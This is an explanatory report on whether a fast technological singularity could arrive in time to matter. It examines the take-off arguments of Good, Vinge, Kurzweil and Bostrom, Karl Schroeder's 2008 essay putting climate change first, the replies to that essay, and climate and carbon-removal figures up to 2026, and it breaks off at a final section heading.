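# Does the technological singularity leave enough time for its predicted effects? Timing objections to fast take-off

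## What the singularity predicts and three ways time could run short

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence makes technical change too fast for people to foresee or control. The word "singularity" was borrowed in the 1950s from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity stops having a finite value. In 1958 Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann about technical progress that kept accelerating, as if towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea that machines would drive it a few years later.

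### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". AI researchers now call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do part or all of the research that produces their successors. The result is usually called superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good also wrote that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine early, so time was a concern from the start. But he gave no duration for any step, and his argument works equally well whether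 each new design takes a week or thirty years.

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the word popular. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- computers that "wake up" and surpass people;
- large computer networks that do so together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
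- biological improvement of the human brain.

All the routes except the biological one depend largely on better hardware, and he expected the event within about thirty years mainly because hardware was steadily improving.

Vinge supported his claim about speed with an analogy. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations even faster would bring a change as large as the one that separates people from other animals. Developments that once seemed a million years off might come within a century, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first superhuman machine. A critic can object that replacing trials in the world with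 simulated ones saves time only as long as the simulations give the right answer.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, instead predicted a singularity by extrapolating long-run trends, above all the exponential improvement of computing, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Under what he called the law of accelerating returns, when one technology nears its limits, another takes over and the trend continues. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam, 2026) summarises his forecast as human-level machine intelligence at around 2029 and a merging of human and machine intelligence at around 2045. Kurzweil expects gradual progress, with no sudden break when machines begin to improve themselves. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that this is hard to reconcile with the other two accounts, since Good expected an abrupt upswing and Vinge held that nobody could forecast past the singularity.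 The difference matters for any argument about timing because Kurzweil derives a date from a trend, while Good and Vinge measure time from the arrival of the first smarter-than-human machine, whenever that comes.

In 2026 several heads of AI companies began to describe the singularity as already happening. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that we are now in it, and Elon Musk posted much the same. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* that the world is in its "early stages". Shivam reads Altman's remark as a claim about a word more than about a new capability, which seems fair. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. The question of time arises from Good's and Vinge's stronger sense of the word,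 a runaway process beyond human control and foresight.

### What proponents expect to follow

Some of the predicted effects are very large. Vinge thought that in the best version of the singularity people could achieve immortality, "or at least a lifetime as long as we can make the universe survive". He admired the engineer Eric Drexler, who in the 1980s had proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines build objects molecule by molecule. Other writers add cures for disease, clean energy and a repaired environment. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who doubts the schedule, lists molecular nanobots, uploaded brains and eternal life, and grants that people may have all of them a century from now.

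In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, the economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The move from farming to industry cut the doubling time by a factor of sixty. Another cut of that size would bring it to three months, and Hanson expects superhuman machines to double the economy at least every quarter and possibly every week. Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of another, but they show that growth rates have changed by large factors before, so anyone who calls such a change impossible has to explain the earlier ones.

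Every prediction of this kind combines two claims, that enough intelligence could bring about the effect and that the effect would follow soon after the intelligence. Critics of the timing can accept the first claim and reject the second.

### How long the take-off lasts

Take-off is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom draws it as a curve of machine capability against time. Take-off begins when a machine matches a typical human adult with access to today's tools and information, and it ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all present humanity combined. Along the way, the system may reach a "crossover", after which its own work contributes more to its improvement than its builders' work does.

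He sorts take-offs by their duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, long enough to train experts, negotiate treaties and try one policy after another. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people can respond with existing institutions but cannot build new ones. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so nearly everything depends on preparations made beforehand. Much of the wider debate uses a rougher division, in which a fast take-off takes days or months and a slow one takes many years.

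Bostrom thinks the slow version improbable. He admits that the precedents point the other way, since the Agricultural Revolution took centuries or millennia and the Industrial Revolution decades or centuries. His case rests on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. After the crossover, the system supplies most of the design effort itself, so each gain in intelligence increases optimization power. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, the doubling time shrinks. If recalcitrance rises fast enough because designers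 have used up the easy improvements, growth slows despite the extra effort. Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative, and without measured values we cannot use it to determine whether a take-off lasts a week or forty years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, warns that in a fast take-off people would have to settle questions such as the rights of digital beings far faster than human institutions normally work, with no time for slow trial and error.

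### Thinking time and calendar time

A mind that runs 1,000 times faster than ours lives through almost three years in a day, but a seedling in its laboratory still grows at its usual rate. If the plant needs two months to flower, the mind waits more than 160 years of its own time to see the result.

Calendar time is time as the outside world measures it, however fast a machine thinks. Some work, such as writing a proof or a computer program or reading everything published on a disease, depends almost entirely on thinking time. Other work has to wait for cells to divide or concrete to set, and a parliament may take a year to vote. Vinge recognized this difference and used the phrase "outside time" when describing a mind that merely thinks fast, which he called only weakly superhuman. He remarked that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without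 reaching one human insight.

Defenders of a fast take-off can use that remark to argue that a mind of higher quality, not just higher speed, might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. Bostrom adds that a fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects or through very small tools, because small mechanisms can move faster than large ones. It could also grow a million seedlings side by side. None of this makes a seedling flower sooner, so the dispute is about how much of the work has to wait for slow physical processes like flowering.

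### Three ways for time to run short

Objections about time come in three kinds. The labels "too-late", "calendar-time" and "loop-time" are this report's own, because the literature has no agreed names for them.

It helps to write the prediction as a sum. Let H be the date when machines reach human level, T the length of the take-off, E the time an effect needs once superintelligence exists, and D the date by which the effect has to be in place. The prediction comes true in time only if

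H + T + E < D

D depends on the problem. For a species near extinction, it is when the last breeding pair dies. For a cure, it varies by patient and comes much earlier for an eighty-year-old than for a twenty-year-old.

According to the too-late objection, superintelligence will arrive after the outcome people hoped it would change has already been settled. H + T alone already exceeds D. Karl Schroeder raised this objection about climate change in *No time for the singularity* (2008). It holds only if there is a deadline after which no amount of intelligence can restore what has been lost. If the damage is reversible, a late arrival means years of harm, but the rescue can still be worthwhile.

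The calendar-time objection concerns E. It holds that the predicted effects depend on experiments, construction or adoption that faster thinking cannot speed up much. A University of Iowa Libraries blogger accuses Kurzweil of assuming that everything in life will change as quickly as microchips do, although evolution and the climate run on geological time. The writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that thinking alone is enough "thinkism". Vinge conceded part of the point for ordinary progress. He thought that, without superhuman minds, it would leave a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He did not extend the worry to a world that has such minds, but a critic can ask why not, if the people and institutions that must absorb the riches are still the old ones.

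The loop-time objection concerns T. It holds that each round of AI improvement has a minimum duration, which limits how explosive the growth can be. Suppose that the first round takes a year and every later round takes half as long as the one before. Since 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many rounds fit into two years, and the result is a mathematical singularity. Now suppose that each round takes at least one month, because nobody can train and test a new system faster. The rounds last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. If every round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth is still exponential and may be very quick, but it no longer reaches infinity by a fixed date. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the minimum duration and the gain per round. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) treats several separate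 feedback loops, each with its own time lag, so a single minimum for the whole process is a simplification.

Each objection can be true while the others are false. If superintelligence arrives in 2045 after a one-week take-off and can complete any project within a month, the too-late objection still holds for a coral species that died out in 2040. If it arrives next year after an equally fast take-off, before any deadline has passed, but needs thirty years of trials to show that a drug slows human ageing, only the calendar-time objection holds. If each round of improvement takes six months and the take-off therefore lasts a decade, the loop-time objection holds, but the delay matters little if nothing irreversible happens in that decade and every discovery reaches the public within weeks.

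Every version of these arguments is compatible with superintelligence being possible, unlike the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, whom Vinge cites as critics of machine minds in general. They also differ from the argument of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, that a "complexity brake" makes research yield less and less for the same effort. A minimum duration for each round limits how many rounds fit into a year, even if each brings as much as the last.

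The reverse of the too-late objection is the claim that superintelligence is so near that slower problems need no attention now, because the machines will arrive before the deadline and deal with them. People easily confuse the two because both compare the same two dates. In Boing Boing's *Karl Schroeder* (2008), a short notice of Schroeder's essay, a reader described the essay's target as people who wait for clever machines to rescue them from global warming. Aaronson rejects the same attitude when he writes that the possible wonders of the next century do not remove the need to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change. The claim requires the take-off and the work that follows, as well as the arrival, to be finished before D, and anyone who holds it must be sure enough of that to leave the problem alone in the meantime.

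## Karl Schroeder's 2008 argument that climate change comes first

Karl Schroeder is a Canadian science fiction writer. In his first novel, *Ventus*, an AI that controls a planet's whole ecosystem fails to recognise the arriving human colonists and knocks them back into the Stone Age, as he recalled in Lightspeed's *Interview: Karl Schroeder* (2014). Since 2003 he has also worked in strategic foresight, which helps governments and companies prepare for several possible futures, and his clients have included the Canadian army, according to Nikola Danaylov's *Karl Schroeder* (2012), an introduction to an interview with him.

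Schroeder wrote "No time for the singularity" for colleagues who used the same material. He said that science fiction writers are generally optimistic about technology even when they are gloomy about humanity, and he called the singularity the ultimate form of that optimism.

### The argument in four steps

The essay is short, and Schroeder does not number his premises, but they are easy to separate:

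1. Suppose that within about 25 years, so by 2033, computers exceed human intelligence and rapidly raise themselves to "godlike status".
2. People have to solve the climate problem within about a decade, so by 2018.
3. After that, some of the damage is permanent, and even a godlike machine cannot undo it.
4. By the time the singularity happens, people will therefore have won or lost already, and it is irrelevant even if it is real.

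Schroeder argues that the singularity will come too late, but he does not dispute how fast it is supposed to go. In the inequality H + T + E < D, he sets H at 2033 and D at 2018. Even if the take-off (T) and the rescue (E) took almost no time, as he grants his opponents, the rescue would still come fifteen years late.

Schroeder calls the singularity a "mythology" and assumes it for the sake of argument without defending the first premise, so his argument is little affected if 2033 turns out to be a poor guess. Vinge's forecast (by 2023) and Kurzweil's (around 2029) also extend past 2018.

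The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Schroeder thought the scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, were far too conservative. He wrote that changes expected in the Arctic in twenty years were already happening, that spring in North America was arriving two weeks early and upsetting the breeding of many migratory birds, and that public debate left out the possible release of methane from the ocean floor. These are reasons to think that warming was running ahead of the forecasts, but they do not show that 2018, or any other year, was the last chance. Schroeder is also not quite consistent about the date. Early in the essay he says the work has to happen within the term of the reader's next government, but a few paragraphs later he allows a decade.

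It is also unclear whether the work has to be started or finished by then. If replacing the world's coal plants takes thirty years and has to be done by 2050, the work must begin by 2020. A machine that could do the same work in five years could start in 2045. Schroeder's decade seems to be a deadline for starting, set by how quickly people can work, and a superintelligence might work much faster. He rules that out with his third premise, that "no amount of godlike thinking can reverse the irreversible."

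### The AI in the last laboratory

The environmental website Worldchanging published the essay on 11 June 2008 with a scene that does not appear in the version on Schroeder's own site. In that scene, an AI becomes conscious in the world's last research laboratory while rioters are kicking in the doors. It has understood everything and starts to explain what must be done, but a starving fundamentalist with flu pulls the plug before it can finish the sentence.

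Schroeder went on, "Okay, so I'm exaggerating." He argued that the rising curve of technology "rides on the back of humanity", and that humanity in turn rides, so far largely for free, on the natural systems that sustain it. Resilience's *Deep thought* (2008), a digest of articles on energy and the environment, reprinted the passage a few days later.

This second argument differs from the four-step version, in which the machine arrives on schedule but cannot undo the damage. In the laboratory, the machine may well have a plan to undo the damage but no working society to carry it out. The second argument could therefore succeed even if every physical effect of climate change were reversible. It also suggests that the dates in the sum are not independent. If the world misses D, H may move further away, because chip factories and research laboratories need electricity, supplies and public order.

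The scene, which Schroeder rightly called an exaggeration, depends on a much stronger claim about the world. Society has to break down almost completely within 25 years. The collapse has to come late enough for one laboratory to complete the most advanced machine in history, but early enough that the country no longer has the power stations and engineers needed to use it.

The Worldchanging text ends with a more sober version of the same idea, which Paul Fernhout copied to a mailing list in 2009. Schroeder wrote that people already have the social stability, resources and technology they need, and lack only the will. In 25 years, he argued, they will still need all of these, but if things continue as they are, they will probably be short of at least two. He presumably means stability and resources, since technology would have kept improving. This version of the argument does not depend on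 riots, because a country that spends its budget on sea walls and food imports has less left for rebuilding its power supply, even if it has a brilliant adviser.

The two texts recommend nearly the same tools. On his own site, Schroeder names wind power as an example of the existing systems people should plan to use. For Worldchanging he adds agrichar, which is charcoal made from plant matter and dug into the soil, and a worldwide halt to coal. He says nobody should count on inventions such as nanobots, trees engineered to absorb more carbon, or a proposed type of fusion reactor called the polywell. In both versions he says that technology is a large part of the answer and that breakthroughs are possible. He objects only to relying on them before they exist. He ends the text on his own site by telling his fellow writers to forget the singularity and write about the present, because the decisive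 moment comes before the singularity.

Readers mostly remembered the laboratory scene. Boing Boing quoted it under the headline "Climate change will outrun the Singularity", and *End of the Week, End of the World*, a post on the website of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, quoted it too. In the game's story, climate change has already done damage by the time the singularity arrives, but the planet is far from destroyed. Schroeder does not discuss that possibility, although it seems at least as likely as ruin. Some of the damage would then be permanent by the time the singularity arrived, but much would still be worth saving.

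### Cascio's reply

Jamais Cascio, who according to Elon University had co-founded Worldchanging in 2003, answered the essay the same month. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) had already complained that talk of the singularity presents technical change as inevitable and people as powerless to affect it. He wrote that some believers treat anyone who tries to divert or prevent the singularity as denying themselves Heaven.

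His reply to Schroeder makes two points. The first is that two of Vinge's four routes improve human minds, while Schroeder considers only computers that overtake people. This matters for the timing because human minds can improve gradually. A climate scientist whose memory or reasoning is ten per cent better is useful that year, whether or not anyone has reached superintelligence.

Cascio's second point is that intelligence well short of superintelligence already helps. A program can find a better shape for a turbine blade even if it is hopeless at everything else. If such tools keep improving, there is no single date H before which machines contribute nothing. Cascio nevertheless accepted the practical conclusion and held that the singularity is "not a sustainability strategy".

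Michael Anissimov and Brian Wang, who both blogged about future technology, joined the discussion, and Schroeder answered on 30 June 2008. He admitted that the essay was "a bit of a straw man argument" and said he had meant to shake technophiles out of their complacency.

How much Schroeder conceded depends on what the technophiles believed. Eclipse Phase reported that many people who expect a singularity look forward to AI helping with the climate crisis. In 2024 Sam Altman named "fixing the climate" among the things he expected from AI. Neither amounts to saying that everyone else can stop work in the meantime. Schroeder aimed the essay at people who would stop, or at least care less, and his admission suggests that he had no particular person in mind. That weakens the essay as a description of its opponents, but its reasoning still applies to anyone who does take that view.

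### What the conclusion needs

To conclude that superintelligence is irrelevant to the climate, Schroeder needs all of the following:

- the deadline comes before superintelligence does;
- what people lose by missing the deadline cannot be restored;
- no useful help comes from AI, or from enhanced human minds, before superintelligence.

Suppose the first condition fails and superintelligence turns up in time. Then it is plainly relevant. But nobody can be sure of this beforehand, and Schroeder's practical advice needs only the uncertainty. Let C be the cost of dealing with the problem now, L the loss if nobody deals with it, and p the chance that a superintelligence arrives in time and fixes everything for free. Someone who waits can expect to lose (1 − p) × L, so waiting is the cheaper choice only if

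p > 1 − C/L

If the loss is ten times the cost of acting, p, the chance of a rescue, has to be above 90 per cent before waiting makes sense. This calculation is crude, because real policies prevent only part of the damage and a rescue would also cost something. But it fits how Schroeder describes foresight work, his other profession. He told Lightspeed that anyone who claims to predict the future is "either crazy or lying", and that foresight work looks for strategies that hold up in a variety of possible futures. Building a wind farm is one such strategy, because it is useful whether superintelligence arrives in 2030, in 2090 or never.

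The essay is weakest on the second condition. Schroeder supports it with the remark that "thermodynamics is thermodynamics", but local changes can be reversed without breaking the laws of thermodynamics. A refrigerator, for example, uses electricity to move heat from a cold place to a warm one. Removing carbon dioxide from the air would take large, perhaps very large, amounts of energy, but thermodynamics does not make it impossible, because the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the sun. Other losses are permanent for a different reason. If a species dies out and nobody has kept its DNA, the information needed to rebuild it no longer exists, and no amount of energy can bring it back. The same is true of a person killed by a heatwave. The condition therefore holds for some of the damage but not all of it, while Schroeder writes of a single "grand battle with fate" that people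 either win or lose.

Even if all the damage were reversible, the case for acting early would be weaker but would still hold, because fifteen years of failed harvests would seriously harm the people who went hungry.

Cascio's reply disputes the third condition, and I think it succeeds. If weaker systems already help, the research that leads towards superintelligence matters for the climate now, whatever happens in 2033, and "forget the singularity" is bad advice about that research. Early help can also move the deadline. If better software makes solar panels cheaper and emissions fall sooner, the world warms more slowly and D moves later. With enough early help, the first condition could fail as well. This is no reason to wait, since the help is only worth having if people install the panels.

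Even when all three conditions hold, Schroeder has shown at most that the singularity is irrelevant to saving the climate, which is narrower than his claim that it is irrelevant. He allows in a parenthesis that the new machines may "run roughshod over us" instead of helping. That would be a good reason to think about them in advance, however the climate turns out.

Fernhout agreed with much of the essay but thought it also missed that what people do now may shape the kind of singularity they get. For example, he said, if the United States came to treat health care as a basic human right, technologies for enhancement and longer life might later reach everyone, but otherwise they might go only to the rich. This supports Schroeder's claim that the years before the singularity are decisive, but it also makes the singularity itself more important.

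### Schroeder's later views

Schroeder became less willing to grant his first premise. In the 2012 interview he considered the singularity possible but not probable, and told Danaylov that it was an old idea, worth using as one perspective among others. He also described a "technological maximum", a state in which everyone has a perfect model of physics and enough computing power to let new designs evolve inside it. Anyone could then copy any machine, and progress would end in a stalemate. This resembles Vinge's picture of trials run in simulation at enormous speed, but with the important difference that Schroeder states openly that the model has to be perfect.

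Schroeder has also kept looking for other roles that AI might play. In the Lightspeed interview he imagined giving a pod of whales a digital wallet and an automated company that sells the benefits their ecosystem provides. In a later conversation with Tristan Markwell he discussed "deodands", his name for AI agents combined with legal rights for nature. *Dragged into the AI hype cycle* sets out an enactivist view of general AI, in which a mind and its environment help to produce each other and evolve together. This view resembles the 2008 remark that technology rides on the back of humanity and nature, but is more theoretical. It is hard to reconcile with the idea of a machine that perfects itself in isolation and then rescues the planet from outside.

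Schroeder's view of climate change moved further than his view of AI. When he and Danaylov spoke again in early 2020, two years after the essay's decade had run out, they discussed how to stay optimistic while humanity's options seem increasingly constrained, according to a note on Schroeder's website (Schroeder, 2020). *Canadian SF Author Karl Schroeder* (Danaylov, 2020) lists among the topics why Schroeder thinks AI is "a bit of a red herring" and why global warming is a constraint to work within rather than a problem to solve. This view of global warming is hard to reconcile with the essay. A superintelligence could arrive too late to solve a problem that has a deadline, but a constraint of this kind lasts for generations, and a superintelligence that arrived in 2033 would have to work within it too.

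## Whether a late superintelligence could still repair the climate

Schroeder's decade ended in 2018 without a superintelligence, and none had arrived by November 2026. He set a deadline for the climate as well as a date for superintelligence, so readers can now check whether 2018 was the last chance and whether any machine could repair the damage done since then.

### The record since 2008

The IPCC had published its newest assessment the year before Schroeder wrote. The panel put warming since the late nineteenth century at roughly 0.8°C. In scenarios that assumed no climate policy, its best estimates for the 2090s ranged from about 2.3°C to 4.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

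Three bodies publish figures to compare with these. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) measures countries' pledges against their temperature goals in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the October 2026 edition. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, tracks temperature, ice and sea level, and its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) covers the year up to September. The Global Carbon Project, a group of more than 140 researchers, adds up carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and dpa-AFX's newswire report *ROUNDUP* (2026) gives the project's latest totals.

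| | Around 2008 | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 from fossil fuels, per year | about 32 billion tonnes | 38.2 billion tonnes (2026, projected) |
| All greenhouse gases, per year, as CO2 equivalent | roughly 48 billion tonnes | 58.4 billion tonnes (2025) |
| CO2 in the air, parts per million | about 385 | 426.8 (2025) |
| Long-term warming | about 0.8°C | about 1.4°C |
| Projected warming by 2100 | 2.3 to 4.5°C | 2.8°C under current policies |

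CO2 equivalent expresses methane and other gases as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. The 2008 figure for all gases is a rough estimate, calculated backwards using the growth rates in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which are 1.7 per cent a year up to 2015 and 0.8 per cent since. The newest CO2 concentration is from National Herald's *Earth accumulating heat at accelerating rate* (2026), and the warming to date is from NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

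Single years can be hotter than the long-term level. Pan (2026), in *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温*, a commentary for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the WMO put January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C, and that the European Union's climate service gives a better than 99 per cent chance that the whole year will exceed 1.5°C, as 2024 did. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, accounts for part of this heat. The 1.5°C limit in the 2015 Paris Agreement refers to averages over decades, so one hot year does not break it.

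The world did not solve the problem within the decade Schroeder allowed, and emissions are now about a fifth higher than in 2008. He also thought the business-as-usual scenarios looked increasingly dire, but recent projections are less so. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives UNEP's projections for 2100 as 2.8°C under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. UNEP's 2025 edition projected less than 3°C for this century, and Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* reported that a decade of policy under the Paris Agreement had helped lower the figure. The comparison with 2007 is loose because the IPCC's older scenarios left out policy. The outlook worsened slightly between UNEP's last two editions, which a co-author quoted by NDTV attributed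 to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

Much of the improvement came from the kind of technology Schroeder told people to rely on. Solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago.

### Whether 2018 was a point of no return

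Others set similar deadlines. In November 2007 Rajendra Pachauri, then chair of the IPCC, said that without action before 2012 it would be too late. In August 2008 the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, began a 100-month countdown, which ended in late 2016. Carbon Brief's headline on UNEP's 2016 edition was that the world had only three years to save the 1.5°C target.

That last deadline turned out to be nearly right. Climate researchers call it overshoot when warming passes a limit and people later bring it back down. In October 2018 the IPCC still described ways to stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, which UNEP defines as less than 0.1°C. The standard pathway started from 2019 and required cuts of 5 per cent a year until 2030. Countries did not make these cuts, and in October 2026 UNEP said this opportunity "has been lost". The chance to meet the strictest target in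 general use with little or no overshoot therefore disappeared at some time between 2019 and 2025, only a few years after Schroeder's deadline.

But the world has other targets to save. Desdemona Despair reprints two newer scenarios, both of which assume strict cuts from 2025:

- In the lowest overshoot scenario, emissions fall by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. Warming has a 66 per cent chance of peaking at no more than 1.7 to 1.8°C, and about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100.
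- In the below-2°C scenario, emissions fall by 11 per cent by 2030 and 24 per cent by 2035, and warming has a 66 per cent chance of peaking at no more than 1.9°C.

If countries carried out their new pledges in full, they would cut emissions by 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. The first scenario will therefore probably become unachievable too, and the second may follow.

A climate deadline depends on a target and on an assumption about how fast people can cut emissions. Once the deadline passes, the best target still available allows more warming. D in the inequality H + T + E < D therefore has a different date for each target. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of CO2 and still hold long-term warming to 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C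 warming target, UN declares* reports a UNEP figure of 130 billion tonnes from 2026 onward. A superintelligence that arrived in 2033 would miss the 1.5°C deadline but could still help to keep warming below 2°C.

### The energy needed to take carbon dioxide out of the air

Schroeder rested his claim about irreversible damage on thermodynamics, so it is worth doing the calculation. About 427 of every million molecules in the air are CO2. Gases mix by themselves, and separating them again takes work. The second law of thermodynamics sets the least amount:

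minimum work per mole = RT × ln(1/x)

Here R is the gas constant, T the absolute temperature and x the fraction of the air that is CO2. At 25°C, RT is about 2.48 kilojoules per mole and ln(1/0.000427) is about 7.76, so the minimum is roughly 19 kilojoules per mole. It rises slightly if a plant removes most of the CO2 from each batch of air, and 20 is a reasonable round number. A mole of CO2 weighs 44 grams, so a tonne contains about 22,700 moles. Capturing a tonne therefore takes at least 440 megajoules, about the energy released by burning 13 litres of petrol.

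The minimum for a trillion tonnes is about 440 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or roughly nine months of world energy use at around 600 exajoules a year. A trillion tonnes is a realistic quantity, since today's excess is about 1.2 trillion tonnes. The air held about 278 parts per million of CO2 before industry, and each part per million added since then weighs nearly 8 billion tonnes.

Real machines need far more energy than the minimum. *A Process for Capturing CO2 from the Atmosphere* (Keith et al., 2018) describes a plant that burns 8.8 gigajoules of natural gas for every tonne it captures, about twenty times the minimum. At that rate, capturing a trillion tonnes would take 8,800 exajoules, or nearly fifteen years of world energy use. (The comparison slightly overstates the plant's inefficiency, because the minimum is measured in work while the gas supplies heat, and no engine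 can turn all of its heat into work.) A superintelligence could at best close part of this gap, because no design could separate a trillion tonnes of CO2 from air with less than 440 exajoules.

Some methods avoid the separation. Some minerals, such as olivine, react with CO2 by themselves and release energy. People would still have to mine and crush more than a tonne and a half of olivine for each tonne of CO2 that it turns into solid carbonate. Plants separate CO2 using sunlight, and digging charcoal into the soil, as Schroeder recommended, can keep some of that carbon out of the air.

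UNEP's lowest overshoot scenario requires removing and permanently storing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over this century, much less than a trillion. Plants like Keith's would need about 2,800 exajoules to do this. Spread over the rest of the century, that is about 6 per cent of the energy the world now uses each year. This is a huge amount of energy for a service that produces nothing to sell except cleaner air, but it is well within physical limits.

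However, the carbon removal industry barely exists. Julia Pongratz, one of the researchers behind the Global Carbon Project's figures, told dpa-AFX that new removal methods offset only 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions in a year. That is about 2 million tonnes, and at this pace removing the 320 billion tonnes would take nearly 150,000 years. Forests can remove part of this carbon dioxide, but UNEP considers it uncertain whether people can expand removal to such a scale. For a late superintelligence, energy might be a smaller problem than the time it takes to build the plants.

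### Heat, ice and species

Removing CO2 from the air does not immediately undo all of its effects. How much a late superintelligence could still save depends on how quickly each part of the climate responds.

Surface temperature responds fairly quickly. In UNEP's lowest overshoot scenario, it peaks at about the time net CO2 emissions reach zero, around 2050, and then falls as people remove more CO2 than they emit. Without removal, it would stay high for a very long time. A contributor to the climate science blog RealClimate (2009) explained that 10 to 30 per cent of any CO2 release stays in the air even after the rest has spread into the ocean and other fast-reacting parts of the carbon cycle. The contributor thought active removal would ultimately be necessary, but warned that the ocean releases some of its CO2 as people take CO2 out of the air, so they have to remove more than the excess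 in the air.

A faster way to cool the surface is to put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did this and cooled the world by about half a degree within roughly a year. A superintelligence, or a few governments without one, could do the same with aircraft. But the particles fall out within a year or two, so somebody would have to keep replacing them for as long as the CO2 remains. They also do nothing about the acid that dissolved CO2 forms in seawater.

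Pan reports that the upper 2,000 metres of the ocean held 19 zettajoules more heat in 2025 than in 2024, with a large margin of error. That gain is about thirty times the energy humanity uses in a year. A superintelligence could not pump this heat out, so it could only change the balance between incoming sunlight and outgoing heat and wait for the planet to cool. According to National Herald, the weather agency describes the ocean's warming as irreversible over centuries to millennia. Schroeder's remark about thermodynamics applies much better to ocean heat than to CO2.

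Warm water expands and land ice melts, so the sea keeps rising long after the air has stopped warming. The rate rose from 2.4 millimetres a year in 1993–2002 to 3.9 millimetres a year in 2017–2026, and in 2025 all 19 of the world's glacier regions lost mass for the fourth year running, according to Pan. Over geological time, the sea has risen by tens of metres for each degree of warming, according to RealClimate. That would submerge most of today's coastal cities, but so slowly that a superintelligence could still intervene partway through.

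Such a rescue still has to deal with tipping points, which are levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing through its own feedbacks, even if the warming stops. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower and warmer air and melts faster. In *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points* (2022), David Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the thresholds for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and for tropical coral reefs at about 1.5°C, with wide ranges. But they estimated that once past its threshold, the Greenland ice would take 1,000 to 15,000 years to disappear, while the corals would die in about ten years.

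A late superintelligence might still save the Greenland ice sheet. In *Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet*, Nils Bochow and colleagues (2023) ran two computer models of the ice under many warming paths. In their models, the ice sheet collapses if warming stays above a threshold somewhere between 1.7 and 2.3°C. But even a peak of 6°C did not destroy it, as long as warming fell back below 1.5°C within a few centuries after 2100. For the ice sheet alone, a superintelligence in 2033 or even 2133 could be early enough. However, a temporary overshoot could still raise the sea by up to several metres before the ice recovered, which would badly harm Bangladesh. Ice-sheet models also leave out some poorly understood processes, so the window of a few centuries is only an estimate.

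Coral reefs have hardly any such grace period, and the Bramble Cay melomys had even less. This small rodent lived on a single low island in the Torres Strait, off Australia, where storms and a rising sea repeatedly flooded the vegetation it ate. People last saw one in 2009, a year after Schroeder's essay, and the Australian government declared the species extinct in 2019. Schroeder's argument was correct for the melomys, but his deadline was several years too late to save it.

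### What AI might save and what it uses

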